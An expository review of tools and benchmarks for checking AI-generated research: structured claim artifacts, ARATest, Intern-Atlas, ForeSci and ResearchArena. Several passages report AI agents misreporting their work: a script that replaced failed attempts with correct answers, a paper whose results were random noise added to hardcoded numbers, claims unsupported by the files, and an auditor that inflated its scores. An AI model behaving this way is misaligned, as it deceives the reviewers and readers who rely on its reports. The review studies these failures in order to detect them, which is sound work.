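Papers often omit details needed to reproduce their results. Liu and colleagues checked 23 machine-learning papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4%. Papers also rarely report failed attempts, though these can account for most of the cost. In 24,008 agent runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering problems, failed runs made up 90.2% of the total cost.

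In an artifact, the claim about long documents becomes an entry with fixed fields:

- Statement: accuracy is lower when the fact is in the middle.
- Conditions: three named models, encyclopedia articles.
- Falsification criteria: any of the three models does at least as well with the fact in the middle.
- Status: supported.
- Proof: experiment 1, which links to its code and results.

Other fields describe the evidence and name any claims that this one depends on.

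A reader could now find the hidden assumption, but would still have to check for it. The settings file would list the maximum length of text that the software passes to a model, and comparing that limit with the lengths of the documents would show that some had been cut.

Liu and colleagues propose three levels of checking. First, a program confirms that every field is filled in and every link points to an existing item. Then a language model judges whether the evidence is relevant to each claim and whether the falsification criteria are usable. Finally, an agent that hasn't seen the results reruns small versions of the main experiments. The long-document study could pass all three levels. The rerun would probably reproduce the gap in accuracy, because the same code would cut the documents again.

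Authors don't have to fill in the folder by hand. One tool builds it from a finished paper and any available code or logs. Another works in the background while a researcher and an AI agent do the study, and labels each entry by whether the person or the AI suggested it.

### Turning a claim into a test

The falsification criteria are still prose, so somebody has to interpret them. *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) replaces that step with ARATest, a library of reusable tests. Liu is also the first author of the artifact proposal. For each claim, an agent or author declares which kind of test applies, which numbers to compare, which cases the claim covers and how to treat rounding. Fixed code then computes the verdict, so no model has to judge the result.

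Suppose the study's table looks like this:

| Model | Fact at the beginning or end (%) | Fact in the middle (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 91.0 | 68.0 |
| B | 89.0 | 70.0 |
| C | 90.0 | 78.0 |

The claim is a comparison, and it has to hold for all three models. For each one, the test computes

difference = middle accuracy − accuracy at the beginning or end

and treats any difference smaller than half of the last printed digit, here 0.05 points, as undecided. The differences are −23, −19 and −12, so the verdict is "holds". If model C had scored 90.1 in the middle, the verdict would be "violated", with model C's two numbers attached as proof. If it had scored exactly 90.0, the verdict would be "inconclusive", because rounding could hide a difference in either direction.

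The declaration also protects a claim from unfair tests. If the authors had said that their claim doesn't apply to a fourth model, a reversal on that model would mark the limit of the claim and wouldn't refute it.

This test would also pass the flawed study, since the table does show the gap. Catching the flaw requires a new experiment. ARATest can have an agent rerun the released code with one setting changed, and raising the limit on text length would close the gap. But someone has to think of changing that limit, which is hard if nobody realised it mattered. ARATest also treats a failure of this kind as feedback rather than a refutation, because the agent may have run the experiment badly.

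### Artifacts compared with papers

Liu and colleagues tested whether agents do better with an artifact than with the usual paper and code. In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 450 questions about 23 papers and seven RE-Bench tasks, and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers. The RE-Bench tasks have no published papers, so a language model wrote a paper-style account of each official solution for the comparison.

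| Questions | Number | With artifact (%) | With paper and code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of the published papers | 230 | 96.7 | 89.8 |
| Content of the RE-Bench accounts | 70 | 92.1 | 51.4 |
| Details that papers often omit | 115 | 92.6 | 67.8 |
| Failed attempts | 35 | 81.4 | 15.7 |
| All | 450 | 93.7 | 72.4 |

Most of the overall gain of 21 points comes from information the comparison agent didn't have, rather than from better organisation. The artifacts drew on the experts' lists of requirements and on logs of earlier RE-Bench runs. Without these, the agent had little chance of answering questions about failed attempts that its materials didn't mention. The first row is the fairest comparison because the answers were in the papers, and the gain there was about seven points.

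In the second test, agents tried to reproduce results from 15 papers, with ten tasks per paper and more weight given to harder tasks. Agents with artifacts scored 64.4%, compared with 57.4% for agents with the paper and code. Agents with artifacts did better on eight papers, tied on five and did worse on two, and their advantage grew from 4.9 points on easy tasks to 8.5 on hard ones. But the marking also used rubric requirements, so the artifacts may have contained part of the marking scheme. The test gives good evidence that agents benefit from details that papers leave out, but much weaker evidence that the four-layer structure itself helps.

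A program scored the third test, which avoids part of this problem. Agents had eight hours and $50 to improve on the official solution to each of five RE-Bench tasks. One agent read a paper-style account, and the other read an artifact that included earlier failures. The agent with the artifact made useful progress sooner on all five tasks. On one, it started on a good approach after nine minutes, while the other agent took more than six hours to notice the same idea.

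Even so, the agent with the artifact finished ahead on only three of the five tasks. On one of the two it lost, it kept to a design recommended in the history, while the other agent won by compressing the input, an idea absent from the history. When the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted those two tasks, it did better with the artifact on both. A record of past attempts may therefore help a weaker agent more than a stronger one, though this is a guess from a handful of runs. The results don't support the statement in the paper's introduction that agents with artifacts "consistently outperform" the others on all three tests.

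### ARATest on real claims

He and colleagues applied ARATest to all 243 claims in 33 existing artifacts. An AI agent wrote the declarations, and a second AI reviewer checked that each one preserved the meaning of its claim. Only 54 claims received a faithful declaration connected to evidence. Of these, 32 held, eight were violated and 14 were inconclusive.

Two of the violations were errors in published papers that their authors have confirmed. One paper says that its method trains a model 8.4 times as fast as a rival method, but the training times in its table give 5,128.3 ÷ 592.1, or 8.66. A reader would have to do the division to notice this. Two other violations were smaller mismatches in the source material. The remaining four came from the artifacts, not the papers. In one, the tool that built the artifact had swapped two column headings. Only half of the "violated" verdicts therefore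 pointed to a real problem in the source.

He and colleagues then altered numbers in tables from two papers to create 553 faults. ARATest found all of them. A model judge given the same evidence found 342, and a judge with a calculator found 319. None of the three raised a false alarm on 19 valid cases. ARATest took about a ninth of the time.

The gap between ARATest and the judges is smaller than it appears from those counts. A judge got credit only if it identified the number that had been changed. In 127 of its 211 misses, the first judge correctly rejected the claim but pointed to a different contradiction. ARATest also started with a correct declaration of each claim, and writing that declaration is the difficult part. The experiment does show that once somebody has stated a claim exactly, ordinary code checks the arithmetic better than a language model.

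New experiments have been less productive so far. Six tests on the released code of two papers gave four "holds" verdicts and two "inconclusive" ones. One of the inconclusive tests showed that a setting stated in the paper differs from the one in its code, and that the difference slightly changes the results. In a later, unsupervised campaign, only seven of 60 scheduled runs produced complete reports.

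### A ledger of 1.92 million numbers

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall et al., November 2026) reports a much larger trial of record-keeping, in which 936 AI agents run by 35 human laboratories wrote 936 studies in twelve weeks. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how the trial worked. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but weren't supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents reviewed one another's work and kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Most experiments were on small language models, so other agents could check the results by running code.

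When the agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. They also found serious faults by reading code. An agent editing the community's own journal looked at the code of three submissions and found a problem in each within 15 minutes. One script had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. A ledger alone wouldn't catch that, because the number in the paper would match the number in the file.

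Reviewers who saw only the text did worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. In another test, an agent turned 276 of the reviewers' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Major criticisms overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases, and minor ones did so in 24 of 120. These rates don't apply to the studies in general, since reviewers had picked out the weak points. But the results show that a conclusion can fail even when its numbers are traceable.

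The agents often interpreted results poorly. Among 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. Linking a claim to its data doesn't prevent this mistake, but it makes the mistake easier for others to find.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the AI agents' research was more rigorous than people's but introduced far fewer new concepts. The evidence for greater rigour is mixed. Two Gemini models compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar human preprints and rated the agents' about two points higher out of ten for rigour, but 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from one laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Studies from the other 34 laboratories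 did not differ significantly from the human ones.

A second comparison found a much larger gap in new ideas. It covered continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies. A solution that beat the strongest existing one appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. However, major conferences had accepted all of the human papers, and conferences favour new methods that work. Nobody had filtered the agents' studies, and the agents got as much credit for negative results as for positive ones. The agents probably were less inventive, but including rejected human papers would give a better idea of how much.

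### Who does the extra work

The most practical objection is that authors would do more work so that others could do less. Ma replies that the author does the work only once, for every later reader. That is worthwhile if enough people check the paper, but many papers get only a few careful readers. Ma calls the overall saving of effort a hypothesis that still needs testing, and warns that journals might demand more from authors without making reviewers' work any easier.

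Recording the study as it happens should take less work than reconstructing it later, but it requires an AI agent to be present throughout the project. The objection is much weaker for AI scientists, which already produce most of the record as text. A benchmark could require this record, and a special issue of *Decision Sciences* already asks for an agent-native artifact with every submission.

### Neat records of bad research

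A system that can invent a plausible paper can also invent a plausible graph linking its claims to evidence. Ma accepts this, and claims only that explicit links make false or missing support easier to spot.

Liu and colleagues planted 115 errors in 23 artifacts and asked a language model to audit them, and it found 95. It caught every claim that cited a non-existent experiment and every narrow result presented as universal, but only five of the 23 experiments that pointed to a non-existent claim. A simple program could catch that last kind. The test didn't include false claims linked to real but subtly flawed experiments, which would be much harder to catch.

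The auditor also graded poorly. For 17 of the 23 artifacts, it rounded its average score up just enough to recommend acceptance. Liu and colleagues suggest that language models should list the problems they find and that a fixed rule should calculate the verdict.

Authors can also game a test by choosing what it covers. If the claim about long documents failed for model C, an author could declare that the claim applies only to models A and B. ARATest would record that choice, and a reviewer could question it, but He and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the reviewer would notice.

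### Claims that don't fit

Most of the claims that He and colleagues examined did not become tests. Of these 189 claims, 123 needed another method of verification, such as a mathematical proof, 49 were too unclear for the reviewers to interpret, and most of the rest lacked usable evidence. The team also designed its tests around the claims it examined, so the share of testable claims in new papers may be lower than the 22% found here.

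Even a vague claim often has a precise consequence that a program can test. If the consequence turns out to be false, that casts doubt on the claim, but passing the test doesn't prove it, so ARATest never upgrades a claim's status after a pass. It also gives no verdict on claims it can't test, which is better than giving a wrong one.

Some whole fields may not suit this kind of record either. Ma expects blueprints to suit interpretive and ethnographic research poorly, and Liu and colleagues have tested artifacts only on machine learning. In laboratory science, even a perfect record would contain only what somebody reported. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, stress that physical experiments are still needed to establish causes, however well AI systems analyse existing data.

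These formats also don't help much with judging novelty or significance. Ma limits blueprints to validity, and Liu and colleagues leave those judgments to human reviewers.

### Records that people can't read

A record made for machines may be of little use to people. The machine-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis is an extreme example. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports that mathematicians are now organising a project to extract a version people can understand. Scientific artifacts are far shorter, but they are also written for programs, and Liu and colleagues remove hedges and connecting phrases from them to save space.

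Linking claims to evidence matters because people still have to decide what to believe. *Symposium*, a system for keeping shared records of AI agents' research, starts from the requirement that researchers can "meaningfully review any AI output" (*Symposium*, 2026).

Ma would keep the paper for reading and use the blueprint for checking. Liu and colleagues go further and would have an AI system generate a paper, talk or slides from the artifact, depending on what the reader needs. Ma's version seems safer for now, because converting between papers and artifacts introduces errors. The tool that He and colleagues used to convert papers into artifacts turned two cautious claims into strict ones, and ARATest then marked both as violated.

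## Building benchmarks from databases of a field's methods and claims

A structured record makes one study easier to check, and a database that covers thousands of studies could also help people write a benchmark's tasks. People who build rediscovery benchmarks turn papers into tasks one at a time, and they have to work out what the agent should find in each.

If a database listed a field's methods, the problem each one addressed and the date it appeared, a benchmark builder could look up problems that several papers mention and nobody has solved, which would make realistic tasks. The builder could also show an agent only papers published by a certain date and use later papers as the answers. Because the database links problems to methods, a grader could mark the agent's choice of problem separately from its solution.

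### Earlier databases

Each nanopublication contains a single statement, its provenance, and details of how the record was created, according to *Nanopublications* (2018). More than 10 million existed by 2018, mostly in the life sciences. The format suits short factual statements, but *Broadening the Scope of Nanopublications* (2013) acknowledged that formal notation might be impractical for most scientific claims and proposed letting authors attach plain English sentences.

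*Open Research Knowledge Graph* (2019) describes a database of what papers contribute. The database stores each contribution as statements that each link two items, and it can compare several papers side by side. According to *An approach based on Open Research Knowledge Graph for Knowledge Acquisition* (2023), it had grown to just over 10,000 papers and 1,000 comparisons. arXiv now receives about four times that many papers each month, so a database that depends on volunteers can't keep up.

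Papers with Code recorded machine learning results by task, dataset and metric, with a leaderboard of the best scores and links to code for each combination. Meta closed the site in July 2025, according to Codesota's *Papers with Code, retired* (2026), but Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* preserves the evaluation tables and about 300,000 links between papers and code. A leaderboard shows which method scored best, but not what problem the method was meant to fix.

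### Intern-Atlas

In *Intern-Atlas*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out to record those problems for AI research. Their knowledge graph draws on 1,030,314 papers from 1965 to 2025 and contains 8,155 methods and 9,410,201 links. Software built the graph in three steps.

The first step matches names, so that "Transformer" and "vanilla Transformer" lead to the same entry. In the second, a language model reads the citing paper and gives each citation one of seven types:

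- Extends: the new method adds a capability to the earlier one.
- Improves: it makes a part work better without changing the core.
- Replaces: it swaps an essential part for a different mechanism.
- Adapts: it takes the earlier method to a new task or kind of data.
- Uses component: it borrows the earlier method as an auxiliary part.
- Compares: it cites the earlier method only as a rival to measure against.
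- Background: it cites the earlier work for context.

In the third step, the model fills in a record for every link except the background ones. The record has three quotations from the citing paper: the bottleneck (what was wrong with the earlier method), the mechanism (how the new method deals with it) and the trade-off (what the new method sacrifices). The model also rates its confidence from 0 to 1. For example, in the link between VGG and ResNet, two networks for recognising images, the bottleneck was that very deep networks were hard to train, and ResNet's mechanism was to add shortcuts around groups of layers.

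A program then deletes any link whose quotations don't appear word for word in the citing paper. It also deletes links whose dates are in the wrong order and links that contradict another link in the opposite direction.

These checks catch invented quotations, but a real quotation can still support the wrong type of link. The authors may also have been wrong about the bottleneck, or exaggerated the faults of earlier work to make their own look better. Because the extraction uses each citing paper's introduction, related work and methods sections but not its results, the graph is a better record of what authors meant to fix than of whether they fixed it.

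### Scoring an idea by its place in the graph

Intern-Atlas can also grade a research idea. It finds the methods that the idea mentions, retrieves related papers and links, and computes scores from 1 to 10 for novelty (N), feasibility (F), significance (S), validity (V) and clarity (C):

score = 5 + sum of (weight × graph statistic)

Novelty, for instance, gains up to 2 points if researchers have rarely combined the idea's methods and loses up to 4 if the idea closely resembles an existing paper. The overall score, which also has to stay between 1 and 10, is

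overall = 0.20N + 0.20F + 0.25S + 0.20V + 0.15C + adjustments

The adjustments are:

- −0.6 if novelty is at least 7 but feasibility is below 4
- +0.2 if validity and feasibility are both at least 7
- +0.4 if significance is at least 6, or +0.2 if it is between 5 and 6
- +0.3 if no score is below 5 and all five are within two points of one another

Suppose an idea scores 8 for novelty, 3 for feasibility, 6 for significance, 5 for validity and 7 for clarity. The weighted sum is 5.75. The idea loses 0.6 for being novel but infeasible and gains 0.4 for significance, so its overall score is 5.55.

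Anyone can trace where those points came from, which is hard to do with a model judge. But the designers chose the weights themselves, and some are questionable. To discourage ideas that only combine fashionable methods, the significance score gives an idea up to 2.5 extra points for little-used methods and subtracts up to 2 for very popular ones. A real improvement to the transformer, the design behind most language models, would lose points because so many people use transformers.

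### How accurate the graph is

Wu and colleagues compared the graph with 30 influential surveys of AI research. A language model extracted each survey's account of how methods developed, and researchers corrected the results. This gave 2,268 methods, 1,462 links and 133 chains of successive methods.

| Measure | Result (%) |
|---|---|
| Survey methods that appear in the graph | 91.0 |
| Survey links that match some path in the graph | 89.7 |
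| Matching paths with the right meaning | 92.0 |
| Methods recovered when tracing the chains | 84.8 |
| Links recovered when tracing the chains | 79.0 |

The results in the last two rows depend on how the software searches. Intern-Atlas explores many possible routes and favours high-confidence links between papers published one to three years apart. The best simpler search recovered only 44.9% of the methods and 23.2% of the links.

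The second and third rows together imply that the graph correctly reproduces about 83% of the survey links (0.897 × 0.920). This is a good result, but the test is lenient because it counts paths that pass through several other methods. The test also measures only omissions, so it would not detect anything the graph wrongly includes.

A direct check of the link types gave worse results. The model that built the graph chose the right type only 70.4% of the time, compared with 93.0% for a stronger model used in audits. If errors were independent, only about a quarter of four-link chains would have every type right. Many of these errors are probably confusions between similar types, such as "extends" and "improves". Such confusions do little harm when someone is tracing a method's history, but they matter more if a benchmark uses the link types as its answer key.

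To test the idea scores, Wu and colleagues extracted the main ideas of 1,200 papers. The average overall score was 8.48 for papers at top conferences, 7.83 at other major conferences, 6.85 at workshops and 5.84 for rejected submissions. On 100 of the ideas, the scores correlated at 0.81 with the ratings of ten AI researchers, compared with 0.58 for a model judge that saw only the idea.

This is impressive for a fixed formula, but it isn't yet evidence that the formula can recognise a good idea in advance. The graph covers work up to 2025, and many of the test papers are from 2025 conferences, so the graph may already have included some of them. The reported averages also don't quite fit the formula. For the other major conferences, the weighted sum of the five average scores is 6.73 and the adjustments can add at most 0.9, so the average total should be no higher than 7.63, but it is reported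 as 7.83. One possible reason is that ideas with no recognised method get a flat score of 6.5.

The graph also helped a language model write ideas, which averaged 7.20, compared with 6.18 for ideas based on a search of Semantic Scholar, a large database of papers. The same formula scored both sets, so part of the gain may come from using the graph both to generate ideas and to grade them. Better evidence comes from blinded experts, who preferred the graph-based ideas in 81% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the alternative. However, they were judging proposals, which can look good and still fail.

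### Questions from papers, code and projects

*HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) starts from 22 papers in *Nature* and *Cell* that came with data and code, so an agent can run experiments, which it can't do on a graph of methods. The papers are on single-cell biology, which measures gene activity in individual cells.

A language model extracted ten candidate findings from each paper, with supporting quotations. Other models matched each finding with parts of the paper's code and assembled those parts into a candidate workflow. People then ran the workflows and kept a finding only if the output matched the published result. They kept 41 of the 220 candidate findings, from 13 papers. Models turned these into 50 open-ended and 50 multiple-choice questions, which people reviewed.

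One open question asks how the activity of certain signalling molecules changes in ageing muscle. The agent gets the data and has to plan its own analysis. GPT-4o then breaks the agent's answer and the published one into single facts and scores the agent's answer from 1 to 5. A 5 requires every published fact and no contradictions, but findings beyond the published ones don't lower the score. In a check on 25 answers, GPT-4o's score was within one point of the experts' typical score on at least 23.

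The best result was 2.58, from Claude Sonnet 4 running in a biology agent called Biomni. An open model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 2.08. Its score rose to 2.40 when a second model criticised the finished analysis, but fell to 1.92 when the second model criticised the initial plan. These are all 2025 models, and current ones would probably do much better.

The grader is given only the final answer. When Panigrahi and colleagues read the work of agents built on open models, they found that some had recalled well-known marker genes instead of running the proper analysis, and some had answered with little or no analysis. The team suggests partial credit for correct steps as a future improvement, and the candidate workflows could supply the steps to check. But each workflow is only one valid route, so the grader would also have to accept others.

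Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery*, grade models separately on whole research projects and on their parts. For the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, experts in biology, chemistry, materials science and physics started with research projects that interested them, divided these into 43 reusable "scenarios", such as predicting the product of a chemical reaction, and collected 1,125 questions about the scenarios.

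GPT-5 had the highest average across scenarios, 0.658 out of 1, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research*. Its scores ranged from 0.85 for planning how to make a molecule to 0.23 for working out a molecule's structure from one kind of spectrum. GPT-5 had scored 0.86 on GPQA-Diamond, a popular test of scientific knowledge.

The evaluation also has eight projects that run as a loop, in which the model proposes hypotheses, a program such as a simulator tests them, and a fixed rule selects the most promising for the next round. Performance on the questions didn't always match performance on the projects. Models were poor at predicting the properties of certain metal compounds, but three models found the best of 1.37 million such compounds within 100 suggestions. Models did well on questions about single steps of chemical synthesis, but often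 failed to produce a valid route with several steps. A benchmark that grades each step of a study should therefore also grade the complete study.

### An illustration: cutting the graph at a date

The following example is invented. It uses the question of how language models handle long documents.

A benchmark builder has a graph of methods for long documents and cuts it at June 30 of some year. The agent can search everything published by then, but the builder hides all later papers and links. Several of the hidden links include quotes about the same bottleneck, that models overlook facts in the middle of a document. One hidden method addresses this by moving the most relevant passages to the beginning and end. The agent has to choose a bottleneck, propose a method, test it and report the result.

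| Step | What the agent submits | How the grader checks it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | Models overlook facts in the middle | Compare with the bottlenecks in the hidden links | Match |
| Method | Repeat the middle passages at the end | Search the earlier papers for the same method | New, but unlike the hidden method |
| Test | Code, data and logs | Rerun the code on hidden documents | Accuracy for middle facts rises from 72% to 81% |
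| Report | "The method closes half the gap" | Compare the claim with the rerun | Correct |

The claim in the last row is correct because accuracy is 90% for facts at the beginning or end, and (81 − 72) ÷ (90 − 72) = 0.5.

If the grader had required the agent's method to match the hidden one, the agent would have failed the second step even though its method works. Later papers are therefore a better answer key for the bottleneck than for the method, which the grader can judge by experiment. If an agent picks a bad bottleneck, the builder could give it the reference one before the next step, so that the mistake doesn't affect its grades on later steps.

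### The closest real version

Nobody appears to have built a benchmark that does all of this. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, but its agents don't run experiments.

ForeSci has 500 tasks in four areas of AI. For each area, the team built a dated map of research directions from papers published before a cutoff, usually September 30 or December 31, 2025. In 125 of the tasks, the agent must name a bottleneck and the opportunity that removing it would create. In the others, it must forecast which direction will gain momentum, rank possible projects or choose where to publish. Later papers provide the answers, often with several acceptable variants.

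Access to the earlier papers helped only a little. Four language models scored between 0.586 and 0.634 without the papers, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well an answer matched later research. The best agent built on each model scored between 0.637 and 0.657 with the papers. Agents often cited relevant evidence and then drew the wrong conclusion from it. One plan scored only 0.200 for its match with later research because it ranked last the problem that should have come first. The same plan scored 0.892 for its use of evidence, so a grader who checked only whether the citations supported it would have rated it highly.

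Other benchmarks cover different parts of the sequence. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tests whether agents can find the papers that inspired a new project when later literature is hidden. *How Much Reasoning Do Retrieval-Augmented Models Add beyond LLMs?* (2026) builds a knowledge graph from papers in a chosen period, but uses it to test question answering. HeurekaBench includes data and workflows but not the choice of a problem. The Scientific Discovery Evaluation uses projects from experts and has no cutoff date.

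### Hindsight and good guesses

A finished graph would still contain some hindsight after its later links were deleted. Intern-Atlas started its list of methods with 247 widely used, hand-picked ones, and took its bottleneck categories from papers at a 2024 conference. A version of its graph cut off at 2018 would still favour methods that later became important, and an agent could use that as a clue. ForeSci avoids this by building its maps only from earlier papers.

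The model may also have seen the later papers in training. Using very recent papers reduces this risk only temporarily. One system in the *ScholarCatalyst* tests ran on a model whose knowledge cutoff was later than all but six of the 207 source papers.

A model may guess the right answer without having seen it. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026) gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions of 2,131 biomedical papers published after its training data ended. The model reported no knowledge of 85% of the findings, but it still gave the right direction and statistical significance for 83% of the findings that reported an effect.

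To address this, the team screened out findings that GPT-6 Sol could predict, then ran every remaining task both with and without data. GPT-6 Astra's pass rate on the final 25 tasks was 50.7% without data and 94.7% with it. A date-cut benchmark would need the same kind of control, especially for bottlenecks, because a generic answer like "it costs too much to run" would fairly describe some bottleneck in almost any year.

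### Surveys as an answer key

Wu and colleagues use surveys as a stand-in for expert consensus. This is reasonable for checking whether the graph contains the well-known methods, but surveys are written in hindsight and give a simplified account, usually of what worked. Comparing the graph with surveys would not penalize it for omitting the same things they do.

Using later papers as an answer key has a similar weakness. They show what researchers went on to study, which depends on fashion and funding as well as merit. An agent that spotted an important problem everyone else neglected would get a low score. Accepting several answers helps only if the key's writers thought of the neglected problem.

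A purely theoretical idea may not mention any method in the graph, however good it is. Intern-Atlas then gives it a fixed score of 6.5. Wu and colleagues chose this after a pilot with 147 ideas, in which scores based on the text alone had almost no correlation (0.08) with reviewers' scores. A fixed score is better than a guess, but it means that all such ideas get the same score, whether they are good or bad.

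### Failures and skills that papers don't mention

If no published paper combines two methods, the combination may be a research opportunity, or researchers may have tried it and abandoned it without publishing. A graph built from papers can't distinguish these cases, and Intern-Atlas adds points for novelty in both. Agent-native research artifacts would record failed attempts, but only for studies that use them.

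Papers also leave out much of what experienced researchers know. *Airavat* (Ramanathan, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that writes programs to study the Internet. In one test, the system had to work out which organisation owns each block of Internet addresses. All 12 programs it wrote ran without errors, but none got a single answer right. They had all failed to remove a catch-all entry from the data, which experts know to do but papers rarely mention.

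A knowledge graph that the team built from 2,021 papers on Internet measurement helped to find the fault. The system compares each planned analysis with the methods recorded in the graph. It flagged that the data needed cleaning and produced a corrected version, but a person had to help fix the same fault in a second data source. When given a clearer question, the system fixed both data sources without help and classified 20 of 22 ownership labels correctly.

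This shows how a graph could supply criteria for intermediate steps, but it worked because at least some papers in the graph discussed the problem. Ramanathan and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't catch a flaw that nobody has documented.

### Fields that fit the format

Intern-Atlas and ForeSci cover only AI, HeurekaBench's questions come from one branch of biology, and the Scientific Discovery Evaluation leaves out earth science, social science and engineering. AI research is probably unusually easy to turn into a graph of methods, because its papers name their methods, cite the earlier methods they build on and often describe those earlier methods' flaws. Intern-Atlas's categories of bottleneck include memory use, training stability and the speed of a finished model, so a similar graph for ecology or history would need new categories. In some fields, the important advances may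 be new observations or interpretations instead of methods.

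## Whether a paper can be judged without its code and logs

Some of the graders described so far read only the finished paper, while others also examine the code and logs behind it. Supporters of grading the paper alone point out that it takes little effort and that peer review usually works this way. Critics reply that an AI system can write a convincing account of work it did badly or not at all, so a grader that sees only the text rewards plausible writing.

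Checking a paper's code and logs can take a lot of storage and time. When *Beyond fabrication* analysed the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown*, 16 exceeded its 10-gigabyte limit, and another 15 had result files so large that the analysis ran out of time.

### What the text alone can show

A program can check much of a paper without its code and logs. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a program that tests whether each reference exists, whether the cited paper has been retracted, and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. The program also compares the numbers in the text with those in the tables. Checking a paper with 50 references takes up to half an hour on one consumer graphics card. In a test with planted errors, the program found 98.5% of them. Human reviewers often don't check references. Samsonau cites an audit that found 100 invented citations in papers that had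 passed expert review at NeurIPS 2025.

The GRIM test, an older method, can find errors without a paper's code or logs by checking whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. If 20 people each answer with a whole number, their average has to be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported average of 3.47 must be wrong. SPOT and FLAWS test whether reviewers can find errors in the paper itself.

Supporters of judging a paper without its code and logs can add that logs are little help in deciding whether a result is new or important. But if an agent invents a result and reports it consistently in the text, tables and figures, checking them against each other will not catch it.

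### 117 papers, with and without their records

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tried both kinds of review on the same papers. In a set-up called ResearchArena, three agents each chose questions, ran experiments and wrote papers three times in each of 13 areas of computer science, producing 117 papers. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code with Kimi K2.5. Stronger models than these now exist.

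First, an AI reviewer from Stanford scored each manuscript from 0 to 10 without seeing any code or logs. It also scored 200 human papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of which the conference had accepted. Claude Code's papers averaged 5.45, between the rejected human papers (5.34) and the accepted ones (5.59).

That sounds impressive until one notices how close the two human averages are. The reviewer separated accepted from rejected papers by only 0.25 points, whereas the conference's human reviewers separated them by 1.52. The AI reviewer's scores had a standard deviation of 0.59 for accepted papers and 0.75 for rejected ones. If both sets of scores follow a normal distribution, the difference between a random accepted paper and a random rejected one has

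mean = 5.59 − 5.34 = 0.25

standard deviation = √(0.59² + 0.75²) = 0.95

The mean difference is 0.26 standard deviations above zero, so the reviewer would rank the accepted paper higher in about 60% of such pairs, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

However, the human figure of 1.52 overstates human performance, because the human scores helped decide which papers got in. A second committee that didn't influence the decisions would be a fairer comparison. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, such a committee had a balanced accuracy of 66%. The ResearchArena team read the Stanford reviewer's comments and judged that it favoured accepting 76% of the accepted papers and 52% of the rejected ones, which gives a balanced accuracy of 62%. The conferences and samples differ, but the AI reviewer may be only slightly worse than a second human committee at predicting decisions.

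The three agents then reviewed all 117 papers with access to the code, logs and results. Separately, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files for mismatches and faulty references.

| Author of the papers | Score from manuscript only | Score with the record | Papers that don't match their files (%) | Papers with faulty references (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31 | 36 |
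| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5 | 8 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77 | 72 |

When reviewers had the record as well as the manuscript, the average score fell by 0.85 points for Claude Code, 0.42 for Codex and 0.86 for Kimi Code. Some of the faults were serious. In one Kimi Code paper on image recognition, the program generated its results by adding random variation to numbers written into the code. That paper scored 4.40 on the manuscript alone and 2.67 from the reviewers with the record.

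But the drops in score don't measure the effect of the record, because the reviewers and their instructions changed too. Codex gave an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code gave 5.69, a much larger difference than any of the drops. Claude Code's papers averaged 2.9 from Codex and 6.2 from Kimi Code, so their average would have risen if Kimi Code had been the only reviewer with the record. The new instructions also required reviewers to automatically reject any paper with a number that contradicted the result files.

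Kimi Code came last under both kinds of review, so the manuscripts alone were enough to identify the weakest agent. Claude Code's lead over Codex shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09, which suggests that its writing had made its research look better than it was. The two kinds of review agreed much less about individual papers. Among Claude Code's 39 papers, the correlation between the two scores works out to only about 0.24, though noisy reviewing would also lower it.

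Reviewers don't always make good use of the record, either. In a paper on compilers, Claude Code reported tests on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. Reviewers who had the record still gave the paper 5.33, well above Claude Code's average. They may have missed the mismatch or thought it minor.

### Reports that the files contradict

The end-to-end part of *AstaBench* compares papers with their records. Each task describes a study in AI or language processing and comes with a rubric of required steps, such as running a particular baseline. For each step, a model judge assesses the report, the code and the other files separately. The agent gets credit if at least one of these shows that it completed the step and none contradicts this.

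| What the report suggests | Final verdict | Share of assessments (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Step completed | Completed | 44 |
| Step completed | Not completed | 16 |
| No evidence either way | Completed | 3 |
| No evidence either way | Not completed | 2 |
| Step not completed | Not completed | 35 |

A grader who read only the reports would have credited 60% of the steps, and 27% of those credits (16 ÷ 60) would have been wrong. The final verdicts can also be wrong, but a person who checked 50 of them agreed with 92%.

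This comparison avoids the main problem with ResearchArena's because the same judge looked at all three sources. But it measures something narrower, since a mismatch shows that the agent probably didn't complete a step, not that the study was bad.

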